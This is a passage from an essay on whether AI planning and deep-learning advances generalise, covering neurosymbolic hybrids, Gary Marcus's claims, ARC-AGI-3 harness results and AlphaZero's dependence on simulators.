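The hybrid solved the three-piece puzzle in 95% of attempts, compared with 34% for the best pure network. On a four-piece version that none of the systems had seen, the hybrid succeeded in 78% of attempts and the pure networks in none. Adding the fourth piece lengthens the shortest solution from 7 moves to 15, so a network that has memorised short sequences will fail, while a planner can keep applying the same rules.

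These networks were not sufficient, even for a small puzzle. But the Tower of Hanoi has exact rules and a definite goal, and a planner should do best on problems like that. Marcus acknowledges that the researchers built the hybrid for this purpose and that combining the two approaches is only a starting point.

A network can also be sufficient on its own but need much more data than a hybrid. Scientific American describes work by Jiayuan Mao on questions about objects in a scene, such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. She says that a pure network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, and that her hybrid needs a tenth as many. The symbolic part here reduces the data needed but doesn't make a new task possible. Whether the network alone is enough depends on how many examples the developer can get.

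In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus goes further, claiming that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic and not because of scaling. He points to a 3,167-line file at its centre, with 486 branch points written as ordinary if-then rules. The file shows that Anthropic used symbolic code, but not how much the code helped. Measuring that would require running the same model without the code and an older model with it.

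ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to such a test, but it doesn't fully support either half of his conclusion. Infobae reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9% with the minimal harness and 99.1% with one adapted to the model, so the surrounding software mattered a great deal. But the best score with the minimal harness also rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November. A revised prompt may explain a little of that rise, but most of it must have come from better models. The scores don't show whether the models improved because of larger networks or better training.

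#### Likely to carry over

AlphaZero's success in three games is the usual evidence that its methods are general. Each of those games has exact rules and a clear result, and search depends on both. With a perfect simulator, a program can look 40 moves ahead without error. If a learned model predicted each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 40 right only 67% of the time. At 95% accuracy per step, that falls to 13%. Because the result is clear, the program can also score any finished line of play without asking a person.

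A network that plays without search still needs a simulator for training. The Generals.io network and DQN both trained in software that ran the game, and AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess. Nobody can run that many practice negotiations or medical treatments and see how each one ends.

Marcus accepted in 2018 that AlphaZero's methods would probably work for other two-player games with no luck and no hidden information. He expected them to be less effective in games less like these, and named Diplomacy as one that would require other abilities. Programs have since done well at poker, Stratego and Diplomacy, but usually after developers added something new, such as a different kind of search or, in Cicero's case, a language model. Developers could reuse deep learning across several of these games more easily than they could reuse any complete program.

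Some of the best evidence for deep learning on tasks without a simulator comes from speech and image recognition, where Constantin found her clearest jumps in performance. Networks for these tasks learned from labelled examples and didn't need a tree search. Those results would hold even if the sceptic were right about every game program. But they don't show that networks can plan without a simulator, which people often want to infer from AlphaGo.

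The puzzle games that Henry, Wexler and colleagues introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) test something closer to that, and GPT-6 Astra worked out their rules for itself. According to ARC Prize, it kept notes in a compact, code-like notation that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and the required order of actions. In effect, it wrote the kind of game description that AlphaZero's programmers had supplied by hand.

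This is good evidence that a modern network can cope without being given the rules, but it isn't a case of AlphaGo's gain carrying over. Astra is a language model that learned from text before it saw any of these games, and it might have done as well if AlphaGo had never existed. The games are also easier in one respect. ARC Prize notes that their mechanics are deterministic and their goals fixed, so a rule the model works out correctly stays true. ARC Prize also says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

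Strength in one field without a simulator may not predict strength in another. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The same model did badly on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, though partly because of the harness. Success in mathematics can also be checked, as it can in chess and Go, because other people or programs can verify a proof. Many practical tasks have no such check, so a developer would need to find a reliable way to tell success from failure before showing that the gains carry over to them.
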